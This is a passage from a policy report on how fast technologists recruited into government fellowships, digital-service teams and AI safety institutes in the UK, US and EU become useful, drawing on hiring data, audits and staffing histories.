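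A job offer at the end of a fellowship sets a rough upper limit on how long the fellow took to become useful. TechCongress fellows spend nine or ten months in their host office, so an office that hires one at the end has probably seen a net contribution by then, or is confident that one is coming. The offer doesn't show whether the fellow became useful in the third month or the eighth. Offers after two-year programs are even less informative. When a Digital Corps fellow gets a permanent job after 24 months, the agency knows the person can do the work, but almost any capable newcomer would have caught up by then.

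Not getting an offer is much weaker evidence about a fellow's effectiveness than getting one, because an office cannot hire anyone without an open post. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 fellows have reached net contribution by month nine. Offices that have a post offer it to 80 percent of those 600 and to 20 percent of the other 400, either because they misjudge them or because they see promise. Everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

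| Share of offices with an open post | Fellows hired | Hired fellows already making a net contribution | Net contributors not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 48 (86%) | 552 |
| 50% | 280 | 240 (86%) | 360 |
| 100% | 560 | 480 (86%) | 120 |

The fellows are equally good in every row, but the conversion rate ranges from 6 percent to 56 percent depending on the number of posts. In every row, a hired fellow is very likely to have been useful, but many useful fellows are not hired unless most offices have room. The middle row's rate of 28 percent is close to TechCongress's 27 percent, so TechCongress's rate is compatible with most fellows becoming useful within the year, though it does not prove that they did. TechCongress's theory is that a useful fellow can persuade an office to create a post. To the extent that this happens, conversion tracks usefulness more closely.

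The federal hiring freeze and dismissals of 2025 showed how much staying in government depends on the supply of posts, because people lost jobs and offers without anyone having judged their work. When the General Services Administration dismissed Digital Corps and Presidential Innovation Fellows in February 2025, two employees told Nextgov/FCW that they could see no pattern in who was dismissed. NASA, the health department and a defense contracting agency canceled job offers to students on CyberCorps, a scholarship scheme that requires its graduates to work in government, Defense One (2025) reported.

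The Digital Corps kept 87 percent of the class that graduated in July 2026. By then, nearly 20,000 technology employees had left the federal government in a single year, and the administration was trying to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists through a new program, the US Tech Force, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told the graduates that government had "starved for talent". After losing so many technologists, agencies have good reason to keep the ones they have, including those who took a long time to learn the job.

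Obligations and habits can also keep people in government. CyberCorps graduates who do not find a qualifying job within 18 months face heavy debt, so a high placement rate for that program would partly reflect the penalty for leaving. The pressure to stay is milder in programs where fellows already hold government jobs and conversion requires little more than paperwork. *Congressional Letter*, in which alumni defend the Presidential Management Fellows program, reports that 87 percent of fellows took a permanent or term position after the two years. Supervisors may have wanted to keep all of them, but keeping them was also the easiest choice.

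High fellowship pay can make fellows less likely to stay in government. Horizon offers fellows in its 2027 cohort a base salary of $130,000, up from $113,000 the year before, and senior fellows at least $190,000. House offices pay legislative assistants much less, so a fellow may have to take a large pay cut to accept an offer from the host office. A fellow who declines lowers the program's retention rate even though the office was satisfied. The more an outside funder pays fellows, the less their leaving indicates about the quality of their work. The number of offers would measure supervisors' opinions better than the number of acceptances, but programs almost never publish it.

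Selection itself raises the share of fellows who stay in government, apart from anything the fellowship teaches them. More than 2,000 people applied for the 70 Digital Corps places in 2024. Every Horizon fellow whom Founders Pledge interviewed planned to continue in public service, though all of them also felt that the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter it. California's program at first chose fellows almost entirely for their academic record, in interviews that resembled oral exams. Some early fellows had trouble settling into the legislature, where they had to work fast with little information, take direction and cover subjects outside their field. So over its first five years the program rebuilt its selection process to look for humility, curiosity and a wish to serve. It now scores candidates on leadership potential first and on scientific and technical ability last.

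Such people probably adapt faster, and they are also more likely to want a career in Sacramento. Either could explain a rise in California's retention rate after the change, so a rise would not show that the monthlong training course had improved.

Fellows who leave government have not necessarily done badly. In Kao and Ji's payroll data, the more productive House staffers left Congress somewhat sooner than their colleagues, probably because other employers wanted them. If the same is true of technologists, a program could raise its retention rate by choosing people with fewer outside offers.

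Surveys of usefulness would avoid some of these problems, and California has tried them. After the program's first decade, 89 percent of 67 former fellows reported that their office had changed course after they pointed out an incorrect technical interpretation, and 56 percent said that this happened weekly or monthly. These figures are likely to be too high because fellows were judging their own influence. The program now surveys fellows after training, and both fellows and their hosts at mid-year and at the end of the fellowship. If it asked hosts at mid-year whether the fellow already saved the office more time than he or she took up, the answers would show to within a few months when fellows become net contributors, whether or not they stay in government.

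## Audits and case histories of government digital services

Digital services, like fellowships, hire technologists for a year or two, but mostly give them delivery work. Public auditors have examined these teams closely, but have seldom done the same for fellowships. The record shows how soon technologists become useful when the task is technical and someone nearby knows the rules. A few projects also changed rules, and those are better evidence about policy work.

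### How the teams recruited and worked

The UK Government Digital Service (GDS) started in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program began placing technologists in US agencies in 2012. Two larger American teams, 18F and the US Digital Service (USDS), followed in 2014. 18F was part of the General Services Administration (GSA) and charged other agencies for its help. USDS worked from the White House budget office on the services that citizens use most.

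18F hired most of its staff outside the ordinary federal process. It had 173 staff in March 2016, according to Powner's *Digital Service Programs* (2016), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GSA had hired 162 of them under a rule that lets agencies appoint qualified people without a competitive examination. It could appoint them for up to two years, then for a second term of the same length. USDS had roughly 100 employees in late 2015, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016).

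USDS grew out of the effort to fix HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, which opened on 1 October 2013 and failed for most visitors. In the second half of October, a small group of engineers, some from Silicon Valley firms, joined the officials and contractors already working on it. On 1 December, about six weeks after the engineers arrived, the health department announced that the site could handle 50,000 users at once. The engineers did not have to learn health policy, and anyone could check their progress by loading a page. The White House badly wanted the site fixed, so officials who might have resisted outsiders had good reason to cooperate.

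The digital teams later tried to recreate these conditions. A USDS project typically opened with a "discovery sprint", a visit of about two weeks in which a few specialists interviewed staff, watched people use a system and reported what was wrong with it. Agencies usually came to 18F with a problem in mind, so its staff, unlike some of the British academic fellows, seldom spent their first months looking for something to do. Career officials who knew the law and the contracts worked alongside the newcomers. In Becker's terms, the engineers brought general skills and the officials supplied institution-specific ones, so the engineers could be useful before they had learned how the agency worked.

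The teams also chose their projects. The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) *2016 Report to Congress* lists three selection criteria in order of importance: the greatest good for the people in greatest need, the likely effectiveness and cost of USDS's involvement, and the chance of reusing the solution elsewhere. The second criterion steered USDS toward problems it expected to solve, so the team's successes overstate how quickly an engineer would become useful on a problem picked at random.

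### A hiring project from start to first result

One USDS project, on how the government chose technical staff, came much closer to policy work, and the team published enough about it for readers to follow its progress.

In an ordinary federal hiring round, applicants rated their own skills on a questionnaire, and human-resources staff, who are seldom engineers, decided who was qualified. Managers often hired no one from the resulting list. The head of USDS said in 2019 that nearly half of the public postings for technical jobs at GS-12, a mid-career grade, ended without a selection (Federal Times, *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process*, 2019).

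In January 2019 USDS and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, began to test an alternative in which specialists judge the applicants. U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) describes how it worked in two departments, Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Interior:

1. Specialists from the agency met human-resources staff in a workshop and agreed on what a new employee must be able to do from day one.
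2. About a week later, the agency posted a short job advertisement.
3. The specialists read the résumés, considering no more than two or three pages of work history.
4. A specialist interviewed the remaining applicants by phone, and those who passed had a second interview that tested a different level of knowledge.
5. Human-resources staff checked the specialists' reasons, applied the legal preference for military veterans, and sent the manager a list of the people who had passed.

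HHS went first and took three and a half months to get from the advertisement to the list of candidates. Interior took two and a half months because the team had learned to run the two interview rounds at the same time and had dropped an inconclusive "borderline" score. Managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the lists, or roughly four months after the advertisement at HHS and three months after it at Interior. USDS published the results that summer.

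| | HHS, before | HHS, pilot | Interior, before | Interior, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants found qualified | 51% | 22% | 95% | 11% |
| People on the qualified list | 124 | 36 | 73 | 25 |
| People selected | 3 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Share of the list selected | 2% | 19% | 0% | 52% |

The specialists rejected far more applicants, and managers selected more of those who remained. Both changes suggest that the lists improved, but the comparison is rough because Interior's "before" figures come from a single hiring round. Each pilot also covered at least five vacancies, and a round with fewer vacancies would produce fewer selections.

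The gain in speed is less certain. USDS compared the 11 to 16 days with a government-wide average of 37 days for managers to choose someone from a list. But the 11 to 16 days cover only the time to the first selection, and the average includes every kind of federal job. The interviews also added work before the manager saw any names. USDS said it had not designed the pilots to shorten hiring as a whole, so they don't show whether the agencies filled these posts sooner than they would have otherwise.

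The method takes a lot of specialists' time. More than 100 to 200 applications would overwhelm a group of eight to ten specialists, so each agency closed its advertisement at midnight on the day it reached 100 applicants. Both advertisements closed within two days. USDS acknowledged that the cap favored fast applicants and people who had heard about the job in advance over the most qualified.

The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* gives totals for 17 completed hiring rounds that served 42 agencies. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 (14 percent) passed the specialists' assessment. Managers selected 406 of those (44 percent), and 274 accepted. That selection rate falls between the rates in the two pilots, so the early results were not a fluke. Nobody has published data on how well these recruits did the job or how soon they became useful. Judging applicants on the work they must do from day one should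 shorten ramp-up, but these figures don't show whether it does.

### When digital staff change a rule

The pilots did not need a new law, but USDS found that agencies did not know they could interview applicants before deciding who was qualified, and wanted OPM's written permission before trying it. OPM gave permission in stages. During the pilots, it changed its hiring handbook to let agencies limit how many pages of work history reviewers read. It later put the whole method into the handbook and into policy memos, according to *CX hiring pilot*, a government account of a later hiring round. Congress did not make specialist assessment part of federal hiring law until it passed the Chance to Compete Act in December 2024, almost six years after the pilots began.

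This project is the best evidence that some delivery skills carry over to policy work. The USDS staff treated a hiring procedure much as they would a website. They identified where it went wrong, tested another version with real users, counted the results and used the first trial to improve the second. They also managed the project, and USDS credited this with keeping the agencies on schedule, since human-resources staff had too much other work to do so. But the USDS staff relied on OPM to explain the competitive hiring rules and decide what they allowed. USDS had also existed for more than four years by then, so the pilots show little about what a newcomer could have done alone.

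Other agencies have used the method for policy posts. Federal News Network reported that the State Department adopted it to hire foreign affairs officers. Specialists can test over the phone whether someone understands arms control or trade law, but they will find it much harder to test whether an outsider can judge what the department's leaders would accept, because most people learn that after they arrive.

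HealthCare.gov is poor evidence that an engineer can learn to advise on policy in six weeks. Unlike a broken page, a bad rule may do harm that takes years to appear, and the people it hurts may never trace the harm to the rule. Nobody inside the health department wanted the pages to fail, but many policy changes take something from a group that will fight to keep it. The hiring pilots avoided such a fight by leaving veterans' preference in place.

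The engineers were also quick because officials handled the institution-specific part of the work. Policy advisers cannot delegate that part, because it is most of their job. A technologist who shares a portfolio with an experienced official might still take on a first responsibility sooner and make fewer serious mistakes. No digital service has tested this, because staff mostly left or moved on to another broken system once a repair was done.

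### What the auditors found

Agencies were mostly happy with the American teams. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* surveyed managers whose projects 18F or USDS had worked on by August 2015. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were very or moderately satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied. All nine who answered about USDS were satisfied, though another four did not reply. Since 18F's customers had usually asked for its help and paid for it, their approval is fairly good evidence that the help was useful to them, but weaker evidence that the public got better services.

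GAO wanted measures of results, and neither team had a full set. USDS had written several goals but set performance measures for only one. Over the next few years GSA gave 18F six goals tied to outcomes, including recovering its full costs, and by November 2020 18F was reporting its results every quarter. The White House budget office never did the same for USDS. In 2021 USDS explained that its published goals were not meant to show whether it was achieving its mission, and that it preferred to report on projects one by one. This is reasonable for a team that might repair a visa database one year and a hiring process the next, but it makes it hard for outsiders to compare the team's cost with its value. The budget office told GAO in December 2022 and again in May 2024 that it would do nothing more about the recommendation.

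Better measures might not have protected the team. 18F had adopted them, and the next administration closed it anyway.

The auditors also found friction with agencies' own technology offices. By law, an agency's chief information officer (CIO) is responsible for its technology, but a digital service team could arrive with White House support and its own mandate. Of four agencies GAO examined in 2016, only the Department of Homeland Security had written down how its digital service team and CIO should work together. Lawmakers at a hearing that June asked whether a model built on short private-sector rotations could last, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016).

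Digital service teams and agency CIOs took years to settle their relationships. HHS agreed in January 2017 that the head of its digital service would have unrestricted access to the CIO and would make recommendations on technology budgets and purchases for the team's projects. That role is close to a policy adviser's, so at least one digital service moved from repairing systems to advising on agency spending. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved its digital team into the CIO's organization in early 2020, almost four years after the GAO audit. 18F also ran into legal limits when GSA offered 18F's services to states in 2016, because White House lawyers still had to work out whether states could pay 18F directly.

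British auditors found similar problems. In 2012, GDS and the departments set out to rebuild 25 heavily used services, called exemplars, by March 2015. Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?* reported that 15 were live by the end and another five were in public trials. But by GDS's own analysis, only six of the live services and two of the trials were integrated (roughly, joined up from start to finish). Most of the others presumably put a better website in front of much the same process. Three years was usually enough to change what citizens saw, but often too short to change how the department worked.

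The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits spending for the UK Parliament, concluded in *Digital transformation in government* (2017) that digital transformation had a "mixed track record across government". One example was Verify, the Government Digital Service (GDS) system for checking identity online. Some services kept other ways of logging in alongside it, which the NAO thought undermined Verify's business case. The auditors wanted GDS to be clearer about its role and to balance checking departments' work with advising them. They noted that GDS was already becoming more collaborative and taking more account of departments' existing systems.

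Four years later the NAO was still describing a pattern of underperformance, which it blamed partly on programs choosing a technology before thinking the problem through. Horton (2021), in *National Audit Office*, reported that the pattern went back 25 years, to long before GDS existed. That suggests the failures come mostly from decisions that departments make before any engineer arrives. The Institute for Government's *Making a success of digital government*, a study of five British programs, likewise lists bringing policy and implementation together among the main challenges. To prevent these failures, engineers have to join earlier, while officials are still deciding what the service is for. That is policy work, and there is much less evidence that the digital teams did it quickly.

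### The US Digital Service becomes DOGE

On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and moved it out of the budget office. Further orders in February gave DOGE a part in cutting staff, removing regulations and ending contracts and leases, so a team that had repaired public services now helped decide which ones to keep. Agencies had to give the team full and prompt access to all their unclassified systems.

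DOGE's staff had this access before many of them could have learned much about the agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the White House organization between January 2025 and January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left those positions by the end of that period. Nine agencies gave GAO details on 64 of these people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training at the agency and only 18 had completed training in managing government records. Some of the rest may have trained elsewhere, since 28 were on loan from other organizations, and the White House did not give GAO its training records. These courses would not have taught anyone how an agency makes payments.

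The best-documented errors happened at the Treasury. In its first twelve weeks there, the DOGE team received broad access to information in three federal payment systems. In February 2025 Treasury officials told a federal court that they had mistakenly given one team member permission to change records in a payment system when he should have had read-only access, and that, as far as they knew, he had not used that permission. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that the Treasury bureau in charge had not fully applied its own data protection controls. GAO later explained that, as a result, one team member had failed to secure sensitive information properly. FedScoop reported that Treasury also failed to tell one departing staff member about their continuing duties to protect the data.

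Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026) blamed both sides, which seems right. A host that cannot brief a newcomer properly should be slower to hand over a payment system. In Britain, unprepared hosts left academic fellows idle for some months, but at the Treasury the newcomers already had access, so the lack of preparation put other people's data at risk.

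Other agencies' records are either better or incomplete. DOGE asked for access to human-resources systems at the National Labor Relations Board, but GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found no evidence that DOGE staff ever used them. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reviewed six agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems but gave GAO too little information to determine the extent of that access. The other two did not tell GAO which systems DOGE could use.

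DOGE claimed large successes. Its website put total savings at $215 billion, including staff cuts and deregulation, according to Burgat (2026), in *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess*. Of that, $110 billion came from ending contracts, grants and leases, which the site listed individually. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) checked those claims and found several problems:

- DOGE reported saving $1.7 billion on a contract for technology services at military hospitals and clinics, but the Defense Department never ended or reduced the contract, so it saved nothing.
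- Of 264 leases on the list, 108 were already being ended when DOGE began.
- The site overstated the savings from leases by more than $80 million.
- GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the savings from grants.

GAO did find potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed, so the total is unreliable but probably not zero.

Inexperience may explain some of the errors on DOGE's site. A programmer can total canceled contracts without knowing, as a contracting officer would, that a contract marked for termination may well continue. But inexperience cannot explain why the errors stayed on the site for more than a year. DOGE also had a political reason to report large numbers, and it did not answer GAO's questions.

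DOGE is a poor test of how long technologists normally take to become effective, because no fellow has had comparable authority and many of DOGE's critics objected to its aims as much as its competence. Its record is still a warning about removing the delays that frustrate newcomers. Clearances, sign-off and limited access slow newcomers down, but also give them time to learn which mistakes are serious.

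### The end of 18F and the start of the US Tech Force

GSA closed 18F on 1 March 2025, after almost eleven years, and dismissed its staff. They had spent years working on other agencies' projects, so the government lost their knowledge of those projects as well as their software skills. Some of that knowledge was specific to government, such as how to write a software contract that lets an agency change its mind, and new recruits from industry would have to learn it.

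By December 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again through the US Tech Force, which offers two-year jobs in agencies and had an initial goal of 1,000 people. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April and had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 of them had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, nearly a year after the launch. Kupor, who runs OPM, said the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

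Much of the time went to steps after selection. By May, OPM had handled applications centrally and chosen people, but 190 of the 200 had yet to start. The Energy Department's CIO said that onboarding was lengthy. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security program for cloud software, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave afterward. The specialists' pilots had kept veterans' preference but applied it only after the interviews, among people who could do the job.

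Tech Force's 500 engineers are a fast start compared with 18F, which had 173 staff after two years, but few next to the nearly 20,000 technology employees the government had lost. Tech Force has not yet published evidence about how its recruits are doing, and almost all of them have been at work for less than six months. Its Pentagon branch, the "War Force", promises young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). If it keeps that promise, some of them will move from delivery to policy work within a two-year term, with little earlier experience of government or policy. Supervisors' ratings at six and eighteen months would show how long that takes.

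The first ten Tech Force recruits will finish their two-year terms around May 2028. Whether the government benefits from what they learn depends on what happens after that. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, reported in November that a House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs.

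## How AI governance institutions have been staffed so far

Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body for advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly test models, and the EU AI Office enforces the AI Act. All three recruit from the same small group of machine-learning specialists but under very different rules on pay and nationality, so their histories give some idea of how quickly a government can hire technical staff and put them to work.

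None of the three institutions seems to have published how long a recruit takes to become useful. The record consists of dates, headcounts, job advertisements, letters from legislators and news reports. Some of the most detailed sources are progress reports that the institutions wrote partly to attract applicants.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute began as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, compared with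 Rajkumar's three. Fifty years could mean ten people with five years each. The figure also doesn't include experience of government, which recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety nonprofits probably lacked.

The taskforce grew this fast by sharing staff with other organizations and forming partnerships. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, agreed to join on secondment, meaning on loan from their organization. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits signed up as partners. AI companies had promised access to their models, and the prime minister's data science team helped supply computing power.

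Ordinary government rules still applied, including Treasury spending controls and restrictions on the jobs officials can take after leaving. Hogarth later told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that the institute's design had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Both can be true if the prime minister's support helped the institute get through the same rules faster.

Pay remained an obstacle to hiring. In its second progress report, Hogarth's team said its hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Pay in machine learning had "ballooned", and leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. The institute can pay more than the civil service normally does, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* notes, but technical staff at top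 AI companies can earn seven-figure packages.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its technical staff grew from one person in June 2023 to more than 30 by 20 May 2024, when it published its *Fourth progress report*. Although the institute is known for its researchers, about 90 of its roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025. The rest worked in policy, strategy and operations. The institute has since reported more than 100 technical staff.

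The AI Security Institute has had at least three directors. Ollie Ilott came from the prime minister's office in 2023. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, would take over. The technical leadership has been steadier. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was chief technology officer by May 2024 and still held the post two years later. The institute also survived a change of governing party in July 2024, though with a narrower remit, which Beaumont (2025) called "clearer, more focused" in *Our 2025 year in review*.

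### The US center and the federal hiring drive

The US AI Safety Institute was set up inside the standards agency NIST. In February 2024 the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, who already worked at NIST, as chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, later joined as head of AI safety. The institute had a budget of $10 million. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online reference work, it signed model-access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. That November it published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

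Meanwhile, President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed agencies across the federal government to recruit AI specialists quickly, an effort officials called the AI talent surge. Agencies used faster hiring rules, fixed-term appointments and existing fellowships such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and the Department of Homeland Security planned its own AI Corps of 50 people. In July 2024, nine months after the order, the White House counted more than 200 hires. That was quick by federal standards, although it came to only a few people per agency.

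President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government began firing probationary employees the next month. Those hired through the drive were obvious targets because none had been in post for more than about fifteen months. At NIST, all probationary staff expected to lose their jobs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported a plan to cut up to 500 NIST staff. NIST's director had already left, and Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Lawfare noted that NIST was losing people while it had a major part in spending more than $50 billion on the semiconductor industry.

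These reports describe what officials planned. There seems to be no official count of how many of the 200 or so hires still worked for the government a year later. Some were probably among the Innovation Fellows whom the General Services Administration dismissed that February. The hiring drive is therefore good evidence that a government can recruit people quickly on temporary terms and lose them just as quickly. It is almost useless as evidence of how long recruits take to become effective, because the dismissals came before most supervisors could have judged their work once they had fully learned the job.

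The institute was not emptied. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September and another on 1 May 2026 (both cited in Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*), so it had either kept enough testers or found new ones.

Its leadership was much less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed Fall's resignation. But in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. NIST's director,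 Arvind Raman, who took charge of NIST only at the end of June, has also run the center since Fall left.

The center now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that it had lost staff and still received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

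Officials and outside experts broadly agree that this is too little. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The think tank IFP also wants Congress to create a foundation that could raise money for NIST, partly to fund ways of recruiting talent.

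### The EU AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer found that the Office had a little over 125 in autumn 2025. By mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had given a figure above 140 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The counts may not cover the same people, but the Office seems to have taken about two years to reach the size announced for its first day.

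Only about half of these people enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that do, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the figure as 36 in late July.

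Transformer reported several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, which is good pay for almost any other job in Brussels but not for this one. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Applications took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface doubted that more hiring capacity would have been enough, because so few AI experts have European citizenship and those in demand often move abroad.

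The Office attracted some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, but at least two staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. Senior posts took longest to fill. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser by about the end of July 2026, some nineteen months after applications closed in December 2024.

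The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sought candidates for about 40 more contract posts to be filled during 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants must register in the EU's central recruitment database, and officials search the applications each time a post opens. Promising candidates may then be given a computer-based multiple-choice test and an interview. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

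In August, when the Office's enforcement powers began, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same 2027 posts, so the new staff would not have been in place when enforcement started. Another 40 people would bring the two units to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

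### Hiring routes compared

| Route | Who used it | What it produced | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hires above normal civil service pay | UK institute | Over 100 technical staff in about three years | Pay still far below AI companies' |
| Contract posts on fixed pay scales | EU AI Office | 27 technology specialists from two hiring rounds in 2024 | EU citizens only; several months' wait |
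| Fast, often temporary federal appointments | US agencies in the hiring drive | Over 200 hires in nine months | Easy to end in 2025 |
| Secondments and loans | UK taskforce; US testing taskforce | Specialists from nonprofits and other agencies | They return to their own employers |
| Part-time academics and expert panels | UK taskforce; EU AI Office | A research director; a panel of 60 experts | Limited hours |
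| Partner organizations | UK taskforce | Existing evaluation methods and teams | Much of the knowledge stays outside government |

The US center also uses several staffing routes. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring, guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. Fellowships such as Horizon's also place technologists in federal agencies, but there seems to be no published count of how many worked at the center.

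Higher pay is only one of several differences from the EU AI Office that could explain the UK institute's growth. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, it had the prime minister's backing, and London already had a large AI industry. Three cases are too few to show how much each of these mattered. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on reducing risks from AI, suggested that the UK jobs may also be easier to fill because many of the staff may work only on advanced models and have no law to enforce.

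The movement of staff between Brussels and London suggests that each body grows partly by taking staff from another. These moves may still have some value. Kao and Ji found that congressional staff who changed offices were almost immediately as productive as before, and someone who has tested models for one government probably needs less time to start testing them for another.

### Testing came early, and acting on the results came late

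Testing a model resembles what many of these recruits did before. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. AI companies employ people to do much the same work, known as red-teaming. By Gathmann and Schönberg's reasoning, someone who moves between two such jobs keeps most of their skill. Turning test results into a rule, a warning to a minister or a fine takes different skills, so one would expect recruits to become effective at testing first.

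| Body | Starting point | First published test or formal enforcement step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | June 2023, chair arrives | May 2024, first technical post on model evaluations | 11 months |
| US center | February 2024, first director named | November 2024, joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 months |
| EU AI Office | June 2024, Office opens | August 2026, first formal requests for information | 26 months |

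These periods include much more than the time staff spent learning. The UK institute spent much of its eleven months hiring. If its team had ten or fifteen people in September 2023, at least half of the 30 or more technical staff in May 2024 had joined less than nine months before the first results came out. So testers can contribute to published work within a year, and probably much sooner, though the dates don't show who did the work or how much help they needed. The US institute published about three months after signing the access agreements. Its staff had British colleagues who had been testing models for longer, and they could not have tested these models properly without the companies' permission, however skilled they were.

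The expected order does not hold if policy work includes general advice and guidance. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" the government's AI safety efforts within about five months of joining, long before the institute published a test. Hogarth was recruiting at the time ("We need more Nitarshans!"), so the praise is generous, but it is the closest any of the three records comes to an individual's ramp-up time. In the United States, the institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024, four months before its first evaluation. NIST routinely writes guidance, and its existing staff already knew how. In Europe, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts, was in effect by August 2025, when the Office still had no power to demand access to a model.

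In all three places, officials have taken longest to act on test results. The causes differ, and the time individuals need to learn does not stand out as a cause in any of the three.

In Europe, the law delayed enforcement. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Legislators set the start dates for the duties and the enforcement powers in 2024, before the Office had hired most of its specialists, so slow hiring can't explain the year between them.

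Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, recalls that the Office supervised them in a "very cooperative" way before its powers began, so its staff had already had up to a year to deal with companies and prepare questions. Anyone who needed six months to become useful had that time before the powers took effect. The three weeks therefore do not show how long staff took to learn to enforce the Act.

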